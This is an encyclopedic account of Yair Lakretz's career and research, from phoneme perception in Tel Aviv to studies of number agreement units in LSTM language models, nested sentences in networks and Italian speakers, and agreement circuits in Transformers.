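# Yair Lakretz: career and research on language in brains and neural networks

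## Training, posts and collaborators

Yair Lakretz is a cognitive neuroscientist in Paris who studies how brains and artificial neural networks process language. He works for the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the Laboratoire de Sciences Cognitives et Psycholinguistique (LSCP), a laboratory of the École normale supérieure (ENS). He mostly studies which mechanisms let a brain or a network handle the structure of a sentence. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a hidden hierarchy of phrases inside phrases, which lets people understand sentences they have never met before. Lakretz (2026) explains in *Linguistic theory and deep language models*, a talk summary, that researchers still dispute whether the brain encodes that hierarchy separately from the meanings of the words. A human brain is hard to examine at that level of detail, but researchers can look at every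 part of a network. Lakretz therefore looks for mechanisms in networks, derives predictions from them and tests those predictions on people.

Three terms recur throughout this work. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict words from their context, usually the next word from those before it. After "The boys near the car", a good language model gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". A *unit* is one artificial neuron in such a network. Its activity is a single number at each word, so one unit produces five numbers over "The boys greet the man". *Number agreement* is the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb and a plural subject takes a plural verb, as in "The boy greets the man" and "The boys greet the man".

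An *attractor* is a noun between subject and verb that can mislead a reader or model about the verb's number. In "The boys near the car greet the man", the attractor is the singular noun "car", which comes right before a verb that must be plural. A *long-range dependency* is a grammatical link between words separated by others that could interfere, such as the link between "boys" and "greet" in "The boys that I met in the park last week greet the man". A *nested dependency* is a subject-verb link that lies wholly inside another. In "The son that the boys observe avoids the car", the pair "boys" and "observe" sits inside the pair "son" and "avoids", so a reader has to remember a singular subject while processing a plural one. Agreement is a useful test because a reader or model that relies on the nearest noun will often pick the wrong verb form.

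### Tel Aviv and the sounds of speech

Lakretz studied mathematics and physics as an undergraduate, then completed a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in neuroscience, according to PRAIRIE, the Paris artificial-intelligence institute where he is a fellow. He then did postdoctoral work at two Paris institutes, the brain-imaging centre NeuroSpin and the Paris Brain Institute (ICM), before joining the LSCP.

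According to his *Teaching* page, Lakretz taught a course on network theory in neuroscience with Eshel Ben-Jacob in Tel Aviv in 2013–2014, and an introduction to computational neuroscience there from 2014 to 2017. He also taught at Bar-Ilan University in 2016. In July 2016 he was still in the student track when he was the named speaker for a contribution to a conference in Trieste (Lakretz, 2016). By September 2018 he listed NeuroSpin as his address, so his doctorate probably ended between those dates.

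His research in those years dealt with phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Linguists describe each phoneme as a bundle of features, such as voicing (the vocal cords vibrate for /b/ but not for /p/), nasality (/m/ and /n/ send air through the nose), and the place where the mouth narrows or closes. The Trieste abstract was about why the number of features two phonemes share doesn't reliably predict how easily they are confused. Counting shared features treats them all as equal, but in *The perceptual structure of the phoneme manifold*, Lakretz, Treves and colleagues found that a mismatch on one feature can make two phonemes sound more than ten times as far apart as a mismatch on another, and that the weight of each feature changes from one language to another.

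Lakretz, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Metric learning for phoneme perception*, set out the full method. They write each phoneme as a row of ones and zeros, one for each feature, and define the distance between phonemes i and j as

d(i, j) = Σ wₖ (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the value of phoneme i on feature k and wₖ is the weight of that feature. With ones and zeros, the formula just adds up the weights of the features on which the two phonemes differ. The researchers also tried a version in which features could interact. It predicted about as well, and they kept the simpler one.

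The researchers estimate the weights from the mistakes listeners make when they hear syllables in loud noise. The share of trials on which listeners mistake phoneme i for phoneme j is cᵢⱼ. The similarity of the two phonemes is S = (cᵢⱼ + cⱼᵢ) / (cᵢᵢ + cⱼⱼ), or confusions divided by correct answers, and the perceived distance is D = −ln S. If listeners confuse two sounds 20% of the time in each direction and get each right 60% of the time, S is one third and D is about 1.1. If they confuse them only 2% of the time in each direction and get each right 80% of the time, D is about 3.7. A learning algorithm then searches for the weights that bring d as close as possible to D over all pairs, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

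To check the result, Lakretz and colleagues held out one phoneme at a time, learned the weights from the others and predicted how different it would sound from them. On two classic English data sets, the learned weights predicted better than all three older measures they tried, including a simple count of shared place, manner and voicing. In English, voicing had the largest weight, followed by nasality, the "sh" and "ch" family, and then sounds such as /w/ and /l/.

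The researchers ran their own experiment for Hebrew, with 32 native speakers and 19 consonants, and found that voicing mattered far less than in English. One possible reason is that English speakers release a /p/ or /t/ with a puff of air, which gives listeners a second clue that Hebrew lacks. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the English ranking. For pairs that differ only in voicing, such as /d/ and /t/, the extra confusion in Hebrew was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.57), and became significant only when the researchers left out pairs made with the lips. Some of the gap may also come from the tasks, since the Hebrew speakers judged whether the middle syllable of three matched the first or the last, while listeners in the older of the English studies had to identify what they heard.

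Lakretz's co-authors included Evan-Gary Cohen, a linguist who had written a thesis on similarity in Hebrew loanwords; Gal Chechik of Bar-Ilan University, who had co-developed one of the learning algorithms the group tried; Alessandro Treves, a neuroscientist at SISSA in Trieste; and Naama Friedmann, who runs the Language and Brain Laboratory at Tel Aviv University. The Collège de France's *Naama Friedmann* profile lists her as professor of language neuropsychology.

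With Friedmann, Lakretz also studied how the brain responds to phonemes. In *Single-cell activity in human STG during perception of phonemes* (Lakertz, Ossmy and colleagues, 2021; the journal misspelled his name), six epilepsy patients listened to syllables and vowels. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The team recorded 45 signals from the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, and 14 responded to the sounds, mostly about 180 milliseconds after a sound began. The responses grouped phonemes by manner of articulation (how the mouth obstructs the air) more than by where the mouth obstructs it. Phonemes that healthy listeners tended to confuse also evoked similar firing.

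The sample is small. Only six of the 14 responsive signals came from single neurons, and the other eight mixed the firing of several cells. The broad pattern is easier to believe because it matches what other groups had found with electrodes that average over large populations of neurons. Lakretz has since used similar recordings to study grammar.

### NeuroSpin and the move to sentences

At NeuroSpin, Lakretz joined Stanislas Dehaene's Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit, and his main subject moved from sounds to sentences. Dehaene was by far his most frequent co-author there. *Selected publications of Yair Lakretz*, a list on the unit's website, has fourteen entries from 2019 to 2023, and Dehaene co-wrote twelve of them. Dehaene's group contributed brain imaging, experiments on people and a broader interest in what sets human thought apart. In 2022, Dehaene, Lakretz and three others published a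 hypothesis on that subject, based on symbols and "mental programs".

Collaborators elsewhere brought the expertise in language models. Marco Baroni, German Kruszewski and Théo Desbordes, then at Facebook AI Research, and Dieuwke Hupkes, then at the University of Amsterdam, worked with Lakretz and Dehaene on the 2019 study that traced number agreement in a network to a few individual units. Baroni and Hupkes also worked on the 2021 comparison of networks and people on nested sentences, with Alessandra Vergallito and Marco Marelli. Jean-Rémi King, who compares brain recordings with the internal activity of language models, wrote with Lakretz and Dehaene in 2020 about what limits people's understanding of nested sentences. He is also a co-author on the recent work on syntax in large models.

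Lakretz also worked on several projects led by other researchers. One was a 2020 study of reading by Oscar Woolnough, Nitin Tandon and colleagues, including Lakretz and Dehaene. It tracked where and when spelling and whole words are processed along the ventral visual pathway, the chain of areas on the underside of the brain that recognises what the eyes see. Lakretz still studies reading, and one of his doctoral students works on how neural models read and repeat single words.

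Alexandre Pasquiou led two papers, in 2022 and 2023, on how well language models fit brain scans. The method is to run a story through a model and test whether the model's activity at each word predicts the scans of people who listened to the same story. Pasquiou's doctoral thesis, *Deciphering the Neural Bases of Language Comprehension Using Latent Linguistic Representations* (2023), covers this work and uses scans of fifty Americans listening to *The Little Prince*. Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, fitted the scans better than fixed word vectors or an LSTM, an older design that processes a text one word at a time. No model explained all of the signal. Training improved the fit, most of all in the regions central to word meaning, but a model that predicted words better did not reliably fit the brain better.

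Pasquiou then trained some models on grammatical information alone and others on information about meaning alone. The regions most sensitive to grammar were fairly localised, while sensitivity to meaning spread widely over the cortex. This suggests that the brain partly separates grammar from meaning, since both kinds of model fitted most of the cortex to some degree. Pasquiou thanks Lakretz for help with his first steps in research.

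Desbordes led the third project, on how the brain combines words into the meaning of a sentence. In *Dimensionality and ramping* (2023), Desbordes, Lakretz and colleagues started from the idea that the dimensionality of brain activity, meaning the number of independent ways it can vary, should grow as a sentence goes on. They looked for this signature in both brains and deep language models. They also looked in both for ramping, which is activity that climbs as the words accumulate.

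### Posts at the ENS

Lakretz joined the LSCP as an AI fellow. An undated ENS-PSL page for master's students, *Yair LAKRETZ*, still lists him as "Junior AI Research Fellow", which must be the earlier post. In June 2023 the jury list in Pasquiou's thesis gave his position as *chargé de recherche*, or research scientist, at the ENS. In 2023–2024 he taught master's courses on analysing data with neural networks at the ENS and on natural language processing at Dauphine University. In 2024–2025 he taught an online course for PSL, the university to which the ENS belongs, on how people and neural models differ in processing language.

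In the same period, he sought the *habilitation*, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research. ENS's *Avis de soutenance HDR* (2024) set the defence for 17 December 2024. The six jurors included Emmanuel Chemla of the ENS and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. The habilitation's title, *Linking Linguistic Theory and Brain Dynamics with Deep Neural Models*, is also the title of Lakretz's website.

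On that site, *Linking Linguistic Theory and Brain Dynamics with Deep Neural Models*, he gives his current role as CNRS research scientist at the LSCP, head of the Linguae-NeuroAI team and PRAIRIE fellow. His biography for a seminar in Montreal on 2 April 2026 lists the same CNRS post, so he held it by then. The team is called "Neuro-Linguae-AI" in the Montreal biography and "Language Processing & AI" in DEC (2026), a report by the ENS department of cognitive studies. According to DEC, the team designs or modifies large language models to get testable predictions about grammar and speech sounds, so the subject of his Tel Aviv work continues in Paris.

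Chemla is Lakretz's closest collaborator of these years. He leads the laboratory's group on language and its acquisition, and he studies meaning in human language and how people and machines learn it. LSCP's *Overview* of its staff lists Lakretz in the same group. The two jointly supervise Pablo Diego-Simón, a doctoral student who studies grammar in humans and language models.

### The CogPlausAI project

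Since October 2025 Lakretz has also coordinated CogPlausAI, a project with New York University that the French research agency, the ANR, is funding with 438,723 euros over 48 months. The project starts from the fact that transformers can keep vastly more of a text available than a person can hold in working memory. Lakretz argues that this makes them poor candidates for models of the brain. He also proposes that limited working memory is an essential catalyst for hierarchical structure in language and thought. On this view, a mind that cannot hold a long string of words has to organise it into phrases, which a network with room for the whole string does not need to do.

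The first aim is to build language models with memory limits similar to people's. The team will compare the models with people on memory tasks and sentence comprehension, and will check whether the models learn language in an order and with an efficiency closer to children's. The second aim is to record brain activity, with fMRI and with electrodes inside the skull, while people process sentences with long-range dependencies. Some sentences will appear in a story and others alone, which gives the experimenters more control. The team will then test how well the new models explain these recordings and existing ones.

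This is an interesting bet because, in Pasquiou's results, the Transformers, which have much larger memories, fitted the brain better than the older designs. That does not refute Lakretz, since a model can predict brain activity well by capturing what the words mean, however it holds them in memory, and none of the models compared had a memory designed to match a person's. But if the new models fit the recordings no better than ordinary Transformers do, and learn the structure of sentences no faster, the idea that scarce memory gives rise to hierarchy will be much harder to defend.

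## How a network tracks singular and plural: the 2019 study

By 2018 researchers broadly agreed that LSTM (long short-term memory) language models were good at number agreement, but they disagreed about why. These networks have gates that control what stays in memory from word to word. Kristina Gulordava, Marco Baroni and others had shown that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word came close to human accuracy, even when an attractor came between the subject and the verb. They also found some evidence that it relied on sentence structure. Tal Linzen and Brian Leonard, and separately Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues, argued that surface shortcuts could explain at least part of the success. A network could, for instance, carry the number of the first noun to the verb, which requires no grammar and works for many English sentences.

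Most of the evidence came from the models' answers. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked inside the network to find the units that carry the subject's number to the verb, and then to find what controls those units.

Lakretz and his colleagues used Gulordava's English network without further training. It had been trained on Wikipedia text, but not specifically on agreement. The network turns each word into a list of 650 numbers, passes the list through two layers of 650 units each, and gives the probability that each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary comes next. The units are numbered 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second.

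The team generated test sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The easiest template produced sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Harder ones put adverbs before the verb, or a phrase such as "near Pat" or "near the car". The team also used a set of natural sentences that Linzen's group had compiled. The network got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

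### How a unit holds on to a number

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, which holds a single number from one word to the next. At word t, the content of the cell becomes

C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t

and the unit sends out

h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)

C_(t−1) is what the cell held before the word arrived. C̃_t is the candidate, a value between −1 and 1 that the network can add to the cell. The other three terms are gates, each between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every word. Despite its name, the forget gate f_t keeps the old content when its value is 1 and erases it when its value is 0. The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network, after the function tanh maps that content to between −1 and 1.

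Unit 776 turned out to carry plural subjects, and it does so with negative values. Here is what happens in it during "the boys near the car greet":

- At "boys", the forget gate drops and clears out the old content. The input gate opens and a negative value enters the cell.
- At "near", the forget gate is high, so the value stays. The input gate is low but not quite shut. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.
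- At "the", the cell keeps its value.
- At "car", the input gate is shut, so the singular noun can't overwrite the plural. The network now has to predict the verb, and the output gate opens.
- The unit's negative output then meets negative connection weights to the plural verb forms. Two negatives make a positive, so "greet" becomes more probable.

Suppose, using invented values, that at "boys" the forget gate f = 0, the input gate i = 1 and the candidate is −0.9, so the cell holds −0.9. If at "car" f = 1, i = 0 and the candidate is +0.9, the cell still holds −0.9, and with the output gate fully open the unit outputs about −0.72. If the input gate had also been fully open at "car", the cell would have held −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 and lost the plural.

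### Removing units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues found the number units by ablation. They set the activity of each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and reran the tests each time. Only two units had an exceptional effect. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 lowered it when the subject was singular. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the harder sentences, and a dash means a loss of less than ten points.

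| Example | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, removing one of the network's 1,300 units reduced its accuracy to chance or not far above it. The third row is a little surprising because the network lost about 21 points without unit 776 even though both nouns are plural and nothing should mislead it.

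On Linzen's natural sentences, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. A search using only natural text would probably have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

The network still handled the easiest sentences after losing any single unit, so it had to be storing number somewhere else as well. To find out where, the researchers trained a simple linear model to read the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the subject appeared. They then applied the model to later words in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject. The model worked for a few words, but at the second noun its score fell to about zero, which is worse than guessing. It was getting the subject's number backwards because the other units had switched to the number of the new noun.

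Ten units in the second layer each behaved like this and had separate connection weights to singular and plural verbs. Lakretz and his colleagues call them short-range number units. Removing all ten lowered the network's accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. These units track only the last noun, which is enough for "the boy probably greets" but gives the wrong verb form for "the boys near the car greet". The long-range units, 776 and 988, seemed to encode the right number almost every time, even when the network chose the wrong verb. The researchers suspected that the short-range units were outweighing them, but left that question for later.

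### The unit that controls the gates

A number unit is only useful if its gates open and close at the right words, so the network must track where the subject's phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that carry information about sentence structure in general. They labelled each word with its tree depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth climbs to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". Depth tends to grow with position in the sentence, so they chose 4,033 words for which the two were unrelated. A regression on the activity of all the units then accounted for 85% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.85).

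A few units had unusually large weights in that regression. Removing them as a group made the network worse at agreement in sentences with an attractor, although for one sentence type the effect just missed significance (p = 0.052). Most of these units had no pattern that the researchers could interpret, but the activity of unit 1150 rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards. This pattern held even when a relative clause put another verb in between.

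The researchers then examined the weights of the connections from unit 1150 to the number units. They expressed each weight as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the average incoming weight.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Between the subject and the verb, unit 1150 is active and pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so they keep the subject's number stored. After the verb, its activity turns negative and both effects reverse, which lets the number units store the number of a new subject. The two number units also inhibit each other, which helps keep the signal clearly singular or plural.

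### Italian, and gender

A result from one network could be a fluke. The 2019 paper addresses this only in a footnote, which reports that the key findings also held in networks with other random starting points and settings. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues checked this much more fully in Italian. They used Gulordava's Italian network and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting values. In each network, they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

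With a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing fewer than four units brought every network's accuracy down to chance, and on average two were enough. Removing more took accuracy down to about 10%, so the networks were predicting the singular almost every time. Accuracy fell less with singular subjects. Lakretz and his colleagues conclude that the Italian networks treat singular as the default and use their long-range units mainly for the plural. The English network, by contrast, had a separate unit for each number. Some Italian networks also used one unit for both numbers, such as unit 815 in Gulordava's, which is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates of the top unit behaved much as they had in English.

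Italian also has gender agreement. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective must be masculine, like "ragazzo". Removing three units brought the networks' accuracy on such sentences close to chance, at about 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones, and neither gender acted as a default.

This makes the number units a solid finding for this kind of network. The evidence for the syntax unit is weaker, because the team lacked the resources to look for one in the Italian network. They assumed that something similar must exist, since that network handled several kinds of long-distance agreement correctly.

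### What the evidence establishes

Ablation shows that the network needs units 776 and 988, but it is weaker evidence that no other units matter. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, including Dieuwke Hupkes, who had also worked on the 2019 study, point out that removing units one at a time can miss units that work together, and that setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily switch its function off. Their algorithm searches for the smallest set of units, and the values to hold them at, that will flip the verb's number while changing the network's other predictions as little as possible.

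On the same English network, the algorithm flipped the verb in 99% of cases using about three units. Over 25 runs, it chose unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44%. It also chose four units that the 2019 search had missed, two of them in every run. By the 2019 numbering, all four are in the first layer. Both number units still matter under this better test, but the full circuit is larger than the original search suggested.

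Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, identified the same two units by calculating how much a change in the subject's number affects the verb along each route through the network. Most of the influence ran along one route, which included both units. They differ from the 2019 study in finding that the two units also matter over short distances, and in how they explain errors. They argue that an attractor leaves the subject's signal intact but sends an opposite signal along an equivalent route, and that the network errs when the second signal is stronger.

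These results reveal less about whether the network uses sentence structure or shortcuts than they first appear to, because the subject is always the first noun in the English templates. A network that just carried the first noun's number to the verb would have passed all of those tests, and it might well have used a couple of dedicated units to do so. Unit 1150 is better evidence for structure, because its activity continues past the verb of a relative clause and ends after the main verb. But this evidence comes from observing the unit's activity, and the 2019 team left agreement across relative clauses out of their accuracy tests. Removing unit 1150 alone also had no exceptional effect, so other units must contribute to the same function. The team concludes that shortcuts can't explain everything and that the network has learned to use sentence structure "to some extent".

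The other limit is the design of the network. All of these models are small LSTMs, and Lakretz and his co-authors acknowledged in the Italian study that networks with other kinds of units might solve the problem differently. They suspected that the gates caused such concentrated codes. Each gate acts on the memory cell of one unit. If a network spread the subject's number over fifty cells, fifty gates would have to open and close together to protect it, whereas a number stored in one cell needs only one set of gates. Older recurrent networks had no gates, and their designers stressed that information was spread over many units. Lakretz and his co-authors offered this explanation as speculation and proposed testing it directly.

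### Agreement in Transformers

Few people now build language models from LSTMs, so the 2019 circuit is mainly of historical interest. Transformers, which replaced LSTMs, have no memory cell to protect. When the verb is due, a Transformer can retrieve whether the subject is singular or plural through its attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to the current one. Transformers also contain ordinary units, which researchers usually call neurons.

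Agreement in Transformers seems to depend on surprisingly few components. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2B by copying activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects. One attention head was mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. It encoded number along a single direction, with singular towards one end and plural towards the other. A few units then responded to that signal. The most important one pushed the prediction towards plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative, rather like unit 815 in the Italian LSTM. The same head worked for English and Spanish, and adding the direction found in English to the model's activity on a Spanish sentence flipped the predicted verb from singular to plural.

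Other models need more units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred units were enough to control agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation resembles the one about gates. A Transformer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single units.

In 2019, Lakretz and his colleagues had also wanted to know how such circuits develop during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied this in eleven Transformers from the Pythia family in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using a diffuse set of units. Accuracy then changed little, but the circuit generally kept shrinking, and the attention heads that carried number information often changed. In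 the largest model, Pythia-1b, the researchers identified a circuit of 18 units and one attention head. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying in its activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The researchers chose some of the units by hand, and other parts of the model also carry some of the signal, so the circuit does not include everything involved.

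Models without LSTM gates also concentrate agreement in a small set of units, so the gates can't fully explain this concentration. The gates may still explain why the LSTMs relied on only one or two units.

Researchers disagree about whether single units are generally a good place to look for meaning. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of units in the Qwen3-32B model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and presented this as a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to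 Cammarata, reported that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many units per word as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

These results mostly concern whether each unit has only one function. The 2019 study showed a rarer case, in which a function depends heavily on one unit. Grammatical number may suit that kind of code unusually well because it has only two values and the network has to track it all the time.

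### The conjecture about the brain

Lakretz and colleagues ended the 2019 paper by conjecturing that the human brain also has short-range and long-range units for features such as number, and that cells which process syntax interact with the long-range ones. They argued that long-distance agreement poses the same computational problem for a brain as for a network, even though the two differ in other ways. Lakretz later looked for grammar in recordings from human neurons. It was easier to first test a different prediction, that a network with only one or two units able to carry a number past an attractor should fail when one long-range dependency is nested inside another.

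## Nested sentences: where networks and people fail

The sentence "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the car" shows why an LSTM should have trouble with two long-range dependencies at once. The outer verb, "avoid", belongs to "sons", and the inner verb, "loves", belongs to "girl". When the network must predict the inner verb, its long-range units are storing that "sons" is plural, and its short-range units have just switched to plural for "fathers". Nothing reliably stores that "girl" is singular, so the network should wrongly predict "love". It should still get the outer verb right, even though that verb is further from its subject.

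Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction in their Italian study, which appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2021. They used four kinds of sentence, translated here:

| | Short inner dependency | Long inner dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

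In the successive sentences, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the long-range units can release one number before storing the next, whereas in the nested sentences the network has to store both numbers at once. Up to the inner verb, a successive sentence differs from its nested counterpart by only one word, "dice" ("says"), so length can't explain a difference in accuracy. The team generated 4,096 sentences of each kind and varied whether each noun was singular or plural.

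### The network's errors

The network made almost no errors on the successive sentences. Activity in the unit that mattered most for number returned to about zero after "says" and rose again at the next subject. In the nested sentences, the same unit held the outer subject's number until the outer verb, and no other unit did the same for the inner subject.

When the two subjects differed in number, the network made more errors on both verbs of the nested sentences, with a larger increase on the inner one. Accuracy on the inner verb stayed above chance when the verb was next to its subject, since the short-range units can handle that. When a phrase separated them, accuracy fell below chance because the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, the error expected from the 2019 circuit. If the network had only lost the inner subject's number, it would have been right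 about half the time.

A reviewer suggested that the network had too little training text. Lakretz and his colleagues replied that it had about 80 million words, while by one estimate children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. Long nested dependencies are rare in Wikipedia, but also in everyday language.

### The experiment on Italian speakers

If people also store number in a few specialised units, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. A mismatch in number between the two subjects should also raise the error rate on the inner verb more when the inner dependency is long than when it is short.

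The researchers tested both predictions on 61 psychology students in Milan, all native speakers of Italian. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb wrongly in the singular or plural, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. The researchers counted an error when a student missed a wrong verb.

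The first prediction held. When a sentence's two subjects differed in number, the students missed more wrong verbs in both kinds of nested sentence, and the increase was larger for inner verbs than outer ones (p = 0.02 with a short inner dependency and p = 0.008 with a long one). This matches the network's behavior and is surprising, because the outer verb is always further from its subject.

The results did not confirm the second prediction. The students made more errors when the inner dependency was long, but mismatched subjects did not increase errors significantly more in that case. Their accuracy on the long inner dependency was only just above chance (p = 0.028), whereas the network's had fallen below chance.

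The main contrast between people and the network therefore depends on a small margin, and chance performance is not quite comparable for the two. The network chose between two verb forms before the verb appeared, whereas the students judged a verb they had already seen. A student who answered "correct" whenever in doubt would miss more than half of the wrong verbs, even if no noun misled them.

Lakretz and his colleagues left two interpretations open. People may have a truly recursive procedure, one that can apply to its own output, so that the same steps handle a clause inside a clause inside a clause. Or people and networks may differ only in degree, with networks managing one long-range dependency at a time and people managing two but failing at three.

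### Why nested sentences are hard for people

Most readers lose track of the nested sentence "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", yet have no trouble with "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away". In *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (2020), Lakretz, Dehaene and King reviewed the rival explanations and added their own.

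One is dependency locality theory, which assigns each word a cost for linking it to earlier words. The cost of a link is the number of nouns and verbs introduced along the way, counting the new word itself. In the sentence about the dog:

- "bit" costs 1 for its subject, "mouse", and 2 for its object, "cat", which makes 3.
- "chased" costs 3 for its subject, "cat", and 4 for its object, "dog", which makes 7.
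- "ran" costs 5 for its subject, "dog".

The theory therefore predicts that readers break down at "chased", the middle verb.

A second explanation is interference. When a verb arrives, the reader searches memory for a matching subject, and similar nouns compete. This explains why a nested sentence gets easier when one of the subjects is a pronoun. A third explanation is surprise. On this account, the difficulty of a word is −log p, where p is its probability given the words before it, and nested clauses are hard because they are rare. The review also covers Paul Smolensky's proposal for storing sentence structure in patterns of activity across many neurons. The number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the structure, so a brain would soon run out of them.

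Lakretz and his co-authors proposed that these failures come from a shortage of specialised units. In the sentence about the dog, short-range units can link "mouse" to "bit" and long-range units can link "dog" to "ran", but no units are free to link "cat" to "chased". Adding units would not help, because training still assigns only a few to long-range dependencies. Unlike the older theories, this one does not require choosing a grammar in advance, because the network learns from text.

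It also fits a known illusion. English speakers often accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which lacks a verb for "nurse". They overlook a missing verb only when it is the middle one. But locality theory also predicts that the middle verb is hardest, so the illusion doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

The proposal has two problems. First, every noun in the sentence about the dog is singular, and its past-tense verbs have the same form in singular and plural, so a shortage of number units can't be why readers fail to understand it. The units that track sentence structure would have to run out as well. Lakretz and his colleagues count these as part of the shortage, but they acknowledge that all their evidence comes from agreement. Second, the proposal makes any two overlapping long-range dependencies equally hard, but people find some combinations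 easier, such as "The news that the nurse who the clinic hired left upset the staff". Lakretz and his colleagues found that their network, like people, did better when one subject was a pronoun, but they left the other differences for later work.

### Nesting deeper than the training data

English and Italian text contains so little deep nesting that a network may never have had a reason to learn it. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, removed that excuse with an artificial language. Every sentence in it is a noun followed by its verb, and with probability p₁ another whole sentence goes in between. The probability that a sentence has exactly d nested pairs is therefore

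P(d) = p₁^(d−1) (1 − p₁)

With p₁ = 0.5, half of the sentences have one pair, a quarter have two and about 3% have five. A second setting controls how many filler words separate the nouns and verbs, so the team could vary length and depth independently.

They trained six types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, and tested them on sentences with up to ten nested pairs. All six could handle longer gaps than they had seen in training, but none could reliably handle deeper nesting. Even the networks with a built-in stack failed, although a stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, as nested pairs require. The LSTMs and the networks designed for nesting did best on the innermost and outermost verbs and worst on the middle ones, much as the missing-verb illusion would suggest for people.

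The study also complicates the original prediction, because having few units does not by itself limit a network to one number. In one LSTM trained on deeply nested sentences, a single unit stored the number of all three subjects in a sentence with three subject-verb pairs. The newest subject shifted the unit's activity a lot and the older ones shifted it less, so the older numbers were stored as small differences that noise could easily wipe out. The Italian network's limit probably reflects how rarely its training text required more. The networks trained on nested sentences had at most 32 units in a layer, so their failure to extend the pattern may not apply to larger ones.

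### GPT-2 and the question of practice

The next test used GPT-2, a family of Transformers that OpenAI had released in 2019. A Transformer can look back at any earlier word, so it should not run out of places to store a number. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) covered four GPT-2 models on English versions of the nested sentences. They were near perfect when the inner subject and verb were neighbours. Adding a three-word phrase between the two, of the "near the car" kind, pushed one condition below chance. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) published the work at a conference under a more cautious title, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*

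No people took this English test, so the comparison with humans relied on results from the students in Milan. Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unfair. Lampinen found that larger models did well once the prompt included a few example sentences, and people had needed practice too.

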